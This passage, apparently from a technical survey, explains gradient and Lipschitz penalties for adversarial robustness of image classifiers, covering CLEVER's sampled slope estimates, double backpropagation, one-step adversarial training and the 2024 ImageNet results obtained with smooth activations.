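Training may not remove the exception, even though it accounts for 91% of the total penalty, because a steep slope can lower the loss. If two training images of different classes are only 0.2 apart and each has a margin of 1, the lead has to change by 2 over that distance, so its slope must average at least 10. Flattening the lead until the two classes tied at one image would raise that image's loss from 0.31 to 0.69, which adds 0.00038 to the average loss over 1,000 points. Removing all of that image's penalty would lower the training objective by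 only 0.00005 with λ = 0.001, the largest value that Hein and Andriushchenko tried for their shallow networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so training would keep the steep slope.

According to *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (2020), the worst-case rise in the loss depends on the largest gradient anywhere in the input domain. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) has separate terms for the average gradient norm and the Lipschitz constant. Its generalisation proofs need only the Lipschitz term, but its defence against attacks drops that term and keeps the average, which it approximates on the training data to make the problem tractable.

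A separate limit on the gradient at each point would stop flat points from offsetting a steep one in the average. *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* (2022) replaces the single weight λ with a multiplier for every point, which increases for as long as the gradient there exceeds the limit. In practice, the method uses gradients only at sampled points, so it does not guarantee that the limit holds between them.

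### Inputs outside the training set

For the kinked function, Ω stays at zero no matter how many training points are added below x = 0.1. The training objective therefore never includes the slope at x = 0.15, which is 10. The classifier labels a test input there correctly, with a lead of 0.5, but the decision boundary is only 0.05 away.

Even a proven guarantee at a training point covers only nearby inputs. If no change shorter than r can alter the decision at a training point, an input at distance d < r from that point has a guaranteed radius of r − d. The guarantee of 0.1 at x = 0 therefore gives an input at 0.05 a guaranteed radius of 0.05, but does not cover the input at 0.15.

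Training and test images usually come from the same source, so a network with small slopes at the training images may well have small slopes at the test images too. The training objective does not determine how closely the two match, so researchers have to measure this for each network.

There are two ways to cover new inputs. One is to apply the theorem to each input as it arrives. The theorem uses the predicted class, so it doesn't need the correct label, but applying it requires a separate bound on the slope around each input. The other is to penalise the Lipschitz constant over the whole input domain. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) analyses such an objective, which adds to the cross-entropy loss a penalty on the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the domain. This replaces an average over training points with a maximum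 over the whole domain. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard (*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, 2025), so practical methods use upper bounds.

### The scale of the scores

Doubling the weights of the three-class linear classifier quadrupled Ω but left the radius unchanged, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient, and both doubled. A simpler example shows how λ sets the scale. Let the lead be ax, with training points of opposite classes at x = 1 and x = −1. For any positive a, the decision boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 from each point. The penalty Ω is a²/2, so halving all the scores quarters it.

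The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinking. Going from a = 2 to a = 1 cuts Ω from 2 to 0.5 but raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31, so the total of loss and penalty rises if λ is below about 0.124. This effect weakens as the lead grows. At a lead of 2, a small increase in the lead lowers the loss by 0.12 times that increase, and at a lead of 5 by only 0.007 times. Training settles at the scale where a small increase in scale would lower the loss by as much as it raises the penalty.

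| λ | Lead at the training points | Cross-entropy loss | Ω | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.005 | 13.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.034 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, Ω falls by a factor of about 170 and robustness does not change. In a real network, a larger λ can also move the decision boundary away from the data, which is the reason for using it. But we can't tell from Ω alone how much of a reduction comes from a better boundary and how much from smaller scores. Comparing two networks by their gradients therefore requires comparing their margins too.

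One remedy is to penalise the gradient relative to the margin. Another is to fix the Lipschitz constant of the lead before training. If this constant is 1, the steepest line allowed is a = 1, the margin at each training point equals that point's distance from the boundary, and training can no longer change the margins just by rescaling the scores.

### Estimating the steepest slope by sampling

Weng and colleagues try to estimate the steepest slope, without bounding it, from gradients at random points, and use the estimate to calculate a score called CLEVER. In their experiments, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from an image, computed the gradient of the lead over one rival class at every point, and kept the largest norm from each batch. The score is the lead divided by the estimated steepest slope, with the result capped at 5.

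The largest slope in a sample can't exceed the true maximum, but it may fall short by an unknown amount, as Weng and colleagues acknowledged. To correct for this, they used extreme value theory. If the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a limiting distribution, it belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and took its upper end as their estimate of the steepest slope. For nearly all images, a statistical test did not reject the fit. But even with a good fit, the samples may have missed a small region where the slope is steeper.

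Such regions are easy to miss in high dimensions. If the kinked classifier has 784 inputs, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and only the first affects the lead, then fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the points within 0.3 of the origin lie beyond the bend. This is because a random change spreads over all the inputs and hardly moves any single one. With R = 0.3, the slope would be zero at all of half a million sampled points, and the score would be 0.3, even though the decision changes at 0.2. Sampling within a distance of 5 would easily find this bend but would miss one further out. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that training on random noise is a very inefficient way to prevent adversarial examples, for much the same reason.

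Weng and colleagues' own results include images for which the score was too high to be a true lower bound, because it exceeded the ℓ2 length of an adversarial change that an attack had already found. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, this happened for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. On two other ImageNet networks, it happened for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess was fairly small.

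Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, each input value is rounded to one of 255 levels per unit before it enters an ordinary vulnerable network. The network behaves almost as before, but its output now changes only in steps. The gradient is zero at practically every point, so CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant and therefore extremely robust.

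CLEVER is only meant for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase has jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with narrow ramps. The function is then continuous, with a finite but very large Lipschitz constant. With a single input value and ramps that together take up a billionth of the range, 512,000 random samples would miss every ramp 99.95% of the time. He also pointed out that rounding by computers can turn a very small gradient into zero without warning. A user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

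In their reply, Weng and colleagues argued that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can see the rounding step and substitute a usable gradient. Because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original, the designer can compute the gradient at the rounded image and treat the rounding as if it had slope 1. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations that hide gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 after reducing the colour depth to 3 bits, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. The transformations no longer made the network look more robust, and Weng and colleagues concluded that they had dealt with Goodfellow's concerns.

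The substitution works when someone knows which step hides the gradient, and Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knew of the problem might be able to fix it. The substitution doesn't help with a narrow steep region that arises from the trained weights. It also doesn't turn the estimate into a guaranteed bound, and the reply still describes CLEVER as an estimated lower bound.

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) made it possible to measure the error by turning the search for the steepest slope into a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, used here to record which ReLU units are on. A solver can find the exact answer for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis compared several methods on networks with three hidden layers, some trained to tell handwritten 1s from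 7s and others trained on synthetic data.

| Method | Type of result | Error, 1s and 7s | Error, synthetic data | Time, 1s and 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled slope | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| Relaxed program | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.2 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| Exact program | Exact | 0 | 0 | 69 s |

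A slope estimate that is 37% too low makes the resulting radius 59% too large. The relaxed program, which drops the whole-number requirement, was off by about as much on the digits and took a hundredth of the time, but it never underestimates the slope, so its error cannot make the radius too large. On the synthetic data, however, both upper bounds were more than four times the true value. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for every ReLU network.

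This trade-off gets worse with depth. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports an average guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of 0.00008 from Fast-Lip, compared with a CLEVER score of 0.0112 and an average attack distance of 0.0218. The guaranteed radius is about 140 times smaller than the CLEVER estimate, and too small to be very useful in practice.

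CLEVER can also make a large error even when most of its estimates are accurate. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared its estimates of the Lipschitz constant with values from a method that encloses the true answer. On average, CLEVER was about 1% too low. But at one point in the training of a 3,000-unit network, it gave an estimate of 127, when its estimates at all other times were below 4. The enclosing method showed that 127 was too high. An overestimate only makes the radius too small, but CLEVER's output alone did not reveal the error.

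Newer estimators have better statistical properties. The one in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) is consistent and asymptotically unbiased, so its error approaches zero as the number of samples grows. It still gives no bound for any finite number of samples. Such scores are easier to defend as a quick way to rank networks, and researchers still use CLEVER for that. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) included it as a baseline in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* when they ranked 14 ImageNet classifiers using ten images per network, which took CLEVER four minutes. They describe the property behind their own gradient-based score as measurable, "not a certified robustness guarantee".

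## Penalising the gradient of the loss

Computing the cross-Lipschitz penalty requires the gradient of every class score, which takes one backward pass per class. An older penalty uses the input gradient of the training loss, which is a single number, so one backward pass is enough regardless of the number of classes.

The two penalties have the same ingredients. For an input whose correct class is y, let p_k be the probability that the network assigns to class k. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

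∇loss = Σ p_k (∇f_k − ∇f_y),

with the sum running over every class k other than y. These are gradient differences again, but each one involves the correct class and counts only in proportion to the probability of the rival.

In the earlier three-class linear example, the scores at x = (1, 1) are 2, 1 and −2, so the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.265 and 0.013. If class 1 is correct, the loss gradient is 0.265 × (−2, 1) + 0.013 × (−3, −1), or about (−0.57, 0.25), with length 0.62. The slope between classes 1 and 3 contributes half of the cross-Lipschitz penalty but very little of this gradient, because the probability of class 3 is only 0.013. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues relate this weighting by probability to the idea that only inputs near a decision boundary need smaller gradients.

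### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the penalty in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), more than twenty years before anyone used the term "adversarial example". They wanted networks to do better on new characters and reasoned that a small change to the input should not change the output. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), they reported significant improvements with several network designs and test sets. The penalty also produced smaller weights, which kept the units in the nearly linear part of their range more of the time.

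Double backpropagation is named for its two backward passes. The first computes the input gradient, and the second, as with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, computes how each weight affects that gradient. According to Etmann (2019), Drucker and Le Cun derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. Etmann's paper, *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, derives them for a much wider range of networks. Most users now rely on automatic differentiation instead.

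ReLU networks complicate the second pass. Each unit has slope 0 or 1, so the gradient of a score stays constant until some unit switches, and then it jumps. The penalised objective therefore has jumps too, though Etmann argues that they cause little trouble in practice. A small change to a bias, the constant that a unit adds to its input, leaves every slope unchanged unless a unit switches. A penalty on the gradient of a score therefore gives training no information about how to adjust the biases, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out. The loss gradient does depend on the biases, through the probabilities p_k, so training can lower a penalty on the loss gradient by changing how confident the network is.

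### The first tests against attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the old penalty as a defence, which they believed nobody had done. They kept the form of Drucker and Le Cun's objective but replaced the squared error with the cross-entropy loss:

loss + λ‖∇loss‖₂².

They used three sets of small images: MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). On each set they trained a network with two convolutional layers in four ways: without a defence, with the gradient penalty, with adversarial training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, and with defensive distillation. Distillation trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier copy produced, with all scores divided by a "temperature" of 50 during training but not afterwards. They chose the λ that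 gave the highest accuracy on validation images altered to fool another network, as long as accuracy on clean images stayed at 97% or more of the usual figure.

They then attacked every network with examples made for each of the four. The penalised networks were fairly robust to examples made for the other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in training, but the penalty generally did better at larger sizes. On SVHN, a network trained with both defences did best against direct attacks and most transferred ones.

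The result for direct attacks was much less encouraging. Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable" to examples made with their own gradients, and those examples fooled all the other networks equally well. An attacker with access to the network will use its gradients, so resistance to transferred examples is weak evidence about the smallest change that would fool it. The method for choosing λ also favoured resistance to transferred examples.

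A small experiment with 11 people suggested that the changes needed to fool a penalised network were more meaningful. Each person looked at 30 images that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, and named the two most plausible labels in order. On MNIST, people thought the wrong answer was the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made for penalised networks and 2.0% of those made for undefended ones. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez also calculated a share of "reasonable" mistakes, which included second choices and images that people found unrecognisable. This share was 41.8% for penalised networks and 26.0% for undefended ones on MNIST (p = 0.07), and 81.5% and 63.3% on SVHN (p = 0.08). The penalised networks in this experiment used a variant of the penalty and a shorter training run, so the figures don't carry over directly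 to the networks in the accuracy tests.

The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. Adversarial training roughly tripled it.

### From one-step attacks to a penalty

Adversarial training with a single small step is almost the same as a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for Goodfellow and colleagues' method, which averages the losses on the clean image and an attacked version of it.

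Let g be the loss gradient at x, and ‖g‖_* its dual norm. By the first-order rule, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_*. The average of the clean and attacked losses is then

½ loss(x) + ½ (loss(x) + ε‖g‖_*) = loss(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_*.

This kind of adversarial training adds a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. With FGSM, which works in the ℓ∞ norm, the penalty is on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. For the earlier gradient (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, the attack raises the loss by 0.7 and the average of the clean and attacked losses by 0.35. If every training image is attacked, the weight is ε instead, as Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi showed in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (2018).

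In this result, the penalty is the length of the gradient, whereas Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised its square. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived the squared version from an attack without a fixed budget. Suppose that a change of length t costs the attacker t²/(2δ), where δ is now a number that sets the price. If the loss has curvature of at most C, the change raises it by at most ‖g‖_* t + Ct²/2. Choosing the best t gives the attacker a net gain of at most

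δ‖g‖_*² / (2(1 − δC)),

as long as δC is less than 1. Penalising the squared gradient therefore lowers an upper limit on what such an attacker can gain. In practice nobody knows C, so it disappears into the choice of λ.

This argument depends on how close the loss is to linear over the length of the step. For example, suppose a linear two-class model's lead (the correct class's logit minus the other's) has slope 2, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at some input. The loss gradient there has size 0.2. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.022, close to the predicted 0.020, but a step of 1 raises it by 0.49, more than twice the predicted 0.20.

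With larger steps, robustness in one-step adversarial training can rise during the first passes through the data and then disappear within a few iterations. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting. FGSM is certain to find the worst change only if the gradient is the same throughout the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured how well gradient directions at neighbouring points agree, where 1 means perfect agreement. When training failed on CIFAR-10, agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. In a very small network, a single convolutional filter was responsible, and setting it to zero raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.71.

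In such a network, the loss is low at the end of the FGSM step but high halfway along it, so an attack with a shorter step would succeed. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that training on images with large loss gradients makes the failure happen sooner. *SORA* (2026) adds that a loss that rises and then falls along the gradient direction must have high curvature there. The penalty and one-step training are therefore equivalent only for small steps.

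Like the cross-Lipschitz penalty, the loss-gradient penalty is an average over training points. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi added a second term for the largest gradient in each batch. On CIFAR-10, the median ℓ2 change needed to fool a 34-layer network was 0.09 without a defence, 0.30 with one-step ℓ2 training, and 0.56 with the extra term and a layer that limits the size of the scores. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra term from that of the layer. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* warns that even the largest gradient over all training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant.

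### Random noise gives a weaker penalty

Adding random noise to training images also amounts to a different gradient penalty. Bishop (1995) derived this penalty in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* for a network with output y(x), target t and squared error ½(y − t)².

Add independent noise with mean zero and variance η² to each input value, then expand the error up to second order. The first-order terms average to zero, because the noise is as likely to push the output up as down. Two second-order terms remain, both proportional to η². One contains the squared first derivatives of the output. The other contains its second derivatives, multiplied by y − t. At the minimum, the output is almost equal to the average target for that input, so the second term drops out on average. This leaves the penalty

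(η²/2) Σ_i (∂y/∂x_i)².

Statisticians call a penalty on squared derivatives Tikhonov regularisation. For the cross-entropy loss, Bishop found a similar penalty in which each squared derivative is divided by y(1 − y).

An adversarial change keeps its first-order effect. In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, random noise moved the output by about 0.006, and matching every sign moved it by 2.4. If the output starts exactly on target, the squared error is 0.00002 on average with the noise and 2.8 with the attack, 150,528 times larger. Noise of this size therefore adds only a very small penalty on the slopes that an attacker would use.

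### Gradient norms and vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the first-order analysis holds for real networks. They trained many six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training in the matching norms, PGD training and the cross-Lipschitz penalty, each at a range of strengths. For each network they measured the average norm of the loss gradient, accuracy on clean images, and vulnerability, defined as the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change.

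Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, however they had been trained. The curves for gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training nearly coincided, as the derivation predicts. Using the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm in the penalty made little difference, because the two norms were almost exactly proportional across these networks. A penalty designed for one kind of attack therefore also protected against the other.

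For a given level of vulnerability, all the gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, including PGD, gave about the same accuracy. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did as well at low strengths, but at high strengths it reduced accuracy considerably more for the same protection. A likely reason is that it flattens the slopes between all pairs of classes, including those irrelevant to the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stress this difference between the penalties but did not test whether it explains the result.

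However, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. First-order predictions are most accurate for small changes, so the close agreement between PGD training and a simple gradient penalty may not extend to larger perturbations.

### Larger images and unseen images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that standard networks start out more vulnerable on larger images. A unit that takes all d input values of an image is usually initialised with random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output at a reasonable size. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the effects of all d weights add up, giving a total proportional to d × 1/√d = √d. They proved that the same growth occurs at initialisation in a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of their design. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies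 d by 64 and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient by 8.

To test trained networks, which the proof doesn't cover, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained eight-layer networks on each size. After training, the gradient norm still grew with √d and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. High resolution isn't bad in itself, since on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into 12 classes, PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness with the full images than with shrunken copies.

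The most worrying result was that the network became more vulnerable on images outside the training set as training continued. After about 50 passes through the data, even without regularisation, the average gradient norm kept falling on the training images and no longer depended on their size. On the test images it rose, and it still grew with √d. Checking only the training set would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network was becoming more robust. Test accuracy kept improving during this period, so stopping early gave a more robust network but lowered accuracy by a few points.

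Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared the gradient at each test image with the average slope between that image and its attacked version. The gradient at the image was only about half as large. This is direct evidence that the slope at a point can understate the slope around it, and they suggest that this gap may explain why PGD training works better in practice than one-step methods.

### ImageNet without double backpropagation

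Double backpropagation was too slow for large networks, so Finlay and Oberman replaced the second derivative with a difference between two loss values. An ordinary backward pass gives the loss gradient at an image. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a direction d. They moved the image a distance h = 0.01 along d, computed the loss again, and used

((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)²

in place of the squared gradient length. The program treats d as fixed, so a second ordinary backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to the weights. Fixing d does no harm to first order: d is already the direction of steepest increase, and turning it slightly hardly changes the slope along it. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

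Training a 50-layer network on ImageNet with the gradient penalty took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty. Earlier groups had used dozens or hundreds of processors for more than a week to train adversarially on the same data.

To measure robustness, they attacked 1,000 images per data set with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. PGD found this smallest change for most images. The table gives error rates under ℓ∞ attacks. For ImageNet, an error means that the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

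| Network | Clean images | Attacks at 2/255 | Attacks at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2 h |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 11 h |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12 h |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5 h |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5 h |
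| ImageNet, no defence | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% | 20 h |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 34 h |

Finlay and Oberman concluded that the penalty was competitive with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it came close, but the network trained with PGD at 2/255 had lower error than both penalised networks. Its advantage over the λ = 0.1 network was small on clean images, but it was clearly better than both under attack. Training with the penalty took about half as long. On ImageNet, the penalty helped considerably against attacks at 2/255 but hardly at all at 8/255. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

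In a later ImageNet experiment, from 2024, gradient penalties came much closer to matching adversarial training when smooth activation functions replaced ReLU. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input gradients and instead penalises the network's response along a set of sensitive directions computed at each training step. This takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, slightly less than three-step adversarial training, but multi-step training is still substantially better at large budgets.

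### What the bounds assume

Finlay and Oberman also derived two lower bounds on how much an input must change before a network misclassifies it. Let the gap be the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap over all inputs, no change shorter than gap/L can alter a correct decision.

The second bound uses the gradient at the image. Let ω(ε) be the largest error, over all inputs and all changes up to size ε, that a straight-line prediction of the gap can make in the unsafe direction. The decision is then safe up to ε if

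gap ≥ ε × (dual norm of the gap's gradient) + ω(ε).

Both bounds are mathematically sound, but each depends on a worst-case value over all inputs, L or ω(ε), which nobody can compute exactly except for very simple networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated these values from samples using extreme value theory, as CLEVER does.

Finlay and Oberman's results show that the estimates can be too low. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, the second bound implied an error of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but the attacks caused an error of 58.7%. For the network trained with PGD at 2/255, it implied at most 16.0% at that distance, but the attacks caused 16.8%. The first bound was useless for ℓ∞ attacks because it allowed an error of 100% at every distance. The abstract uses the phrase "theoretical certification", but the text describes the estimated bounds as heuristic measures.

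The actual certificates came from a different technique, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the certified error was 63% with the gradient penalty and 43% with the best method in the comparison. These certificates apply to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network's answer on a single image.

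### How larger scores hide the slope

The loss gradient can become tiny because the network is very confident, even though the decision boundary has not moved. The cross-Lipschitz penalty does not share this weakness.

In the earlier linear two-class model with slope 2, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of log 9, about 2.2, so the boundary is 2.2/2 = 1.10 away. The loss gradient is the probability of the wrong class times the slope, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The next step is to multiply both scores by five.

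| | Original scores | Scores times five |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Slope of the lead | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.1 | 0.000017 |
| Loss gradient | 0.2 | 0.00017 |
| Straight-line estimate of the distance | 2.9 | 4,100 |
| Actual distance to the boundary | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The slope grows fivefold, but the probability of the wrong class falls by a factor of almost 6,000. The estimate in the table divides the rise in loss needed to change the decision by the loss gradient, a formula from *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*. The estimate was already too high and is now absurdly so. The cross-Lipschitz penalty would grow 25-fold, so it would at least discourage this scaling.

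Training can exploit this weakness by increasing the scores. For a point at distance 1 from the boundary, the loss gradient grows with the scores until the lead reaches about 1.28. After that, larger scores reduce both the loss and the penalty. In a real data set, images close to the boundary limit this effect. With a slope of 10, a point 0.1 from the boundary has a loss gradient of 2.7, so it dominates the average. Training can then reduce the penalty by moving the boundary away from that point.

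Finlay and Oberman's first bound remains correct under such scaling if L is exact. In the example, the gap is 0.8 and L is 1, so the guaranteed distance is 0.8. After the scaling, the gap is almost 1 but L is 5, so the guaranteed distance drops to about 0.2, which is still correct but smaller than necessary.

The penalised networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez did not show this kind of overconfidence, and gave the classes they rejected higher probabilities than the other networks did. The distilled networks were overconfident because removing the temperature of 50 after training multiplied their scores by 50. On MNIST and notMNIST, this made the loss gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. FGSM then left the images unchanged, so the networks seemed robust, but adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled them.

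The effect also occurs in networks that process text. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) scaled up the scores of a trained film-review classifier, which left its answers and its 89% accuracy unchanged. Its accuracy under one word-replacement attack rose from 18% to 54%, because replacing words now hardly changed the probabilities that guided the attack. Some forms of adversarial training produced the same overconfidence by accident. An attacker can undo the scaling by first dividing the scores by a suitable constant, which removes most of the apparent robustness. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the scores in every robustness test.

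## The ImageNet experiment with smooth activations

Before 2024, gradient penalties had worked poorly on large images. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet network withstood some attacks at 2/255 but failed on almost every image at 8/255. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet with a gradient penalty, training only on unaltered images. They attributed the improvement mainly to the activation function, because the penalty worked with smooth activations and failed with ReLU.

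### The objective and the network

They minimised

0.8 × loss + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖∇loss‖₁,

where the loss is the cross-entropy, the gradient is taken at the network's input, and ε is 4/255. The network receives pixel values after division by σ = 0.225, so a change of 4/255 in the image becomes a change of about 0.07 at the input. By the first-order rule, (ε/σ)‖∇loss‖₁ is the amount by which an ℓ∞ attack with the full budget would raise the loss. Because 1.2 is 1.5 times 0.8, the objective is, to first order, the same as training against a one-step attack of 6/255. But it never computes an attacked image.

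The main network was Swin-B, a vision transformer with about 88 million weights, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from different patches. Swin-B uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from weights pretrained for ordinary classification and trained for 100 passes through the data, which took about a week on eight graphics cards. For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially, also from pretrained weights, using three-step PGD at 4/255 and the best recipe then available.

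### Accuracy, budget and cost

| Swin-B on ImageNet | Clean images | AutoAttack 1/255 | AutoAttack 2/255 | AutoAttack 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with 63% of the computation. The gap was 4.5 points at 4/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. However, the adversarial training was designed for 4/255, and as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note, adversarial training at a smaller budget might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255.

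For larger budgets they used 100 steps of PGD, which is faster than AutoAttack but weaker. The gap grew with the budget but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. The penalised network classified roughly a tenth or more of the images correctly at budgets up to 12/255. Its accuracy declined surprisingly slowly for a method that uses only the slope at the original image.

The penalty takes less computation than three-step PGD training because it avoids the attack. Ordinary training needs two passes through the network per batch, one forward and one backward. Three PGD steps add six more, for a total of eight, while training with the penalty needs five in total. One-step adversarial training would need only four, but it led to catastrophic overfitting when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on Swin-B. After 57 epochs, that network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD. The penalised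 network did not overfit in this way.

Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48%, the highest achieved by changing the weights. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, to just over 76%. Adversarial training was more accurate than this setting on both clean and attacked images, so the penalty's only remaining advantage was that it required less computation.

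### Why ReLU made the penalty fail

To isolate the effect of the activation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with ReLU units, and made two copies with smooth activations, one using GELU and the other SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Changing the activations reduced the copies' accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained all three networks with standard training. They then trained each for 50 passes with the gradient penalty and, separately, with three-step PGD.

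| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The gain with the penalty is far too large to be a general benefit of smooth activations.

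For example, suppose a network has one input x, and the lead of the correct class is 1 − 10·max(0, x − b), with the bend at b = 0.1. At a training point x = 0.11, the slope has size 10, and moving the bend just past 0.11 would remove it. But the size is 10 for every b below 0.11, so its derivative with respect to b is zero, and a penalty on the slope gives no gradient for moving the bend. If b passes 0.11 for some other reason, the penalty drops suddenly to zero.

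If a softplus curve with constant 100 replaces the corner, the slope at the training point becomes 7.3, and raising b by 0.001 lowers the slope by about 0.2. The training algorithm can now calculate which way to move the bend and roughly how much that will help.

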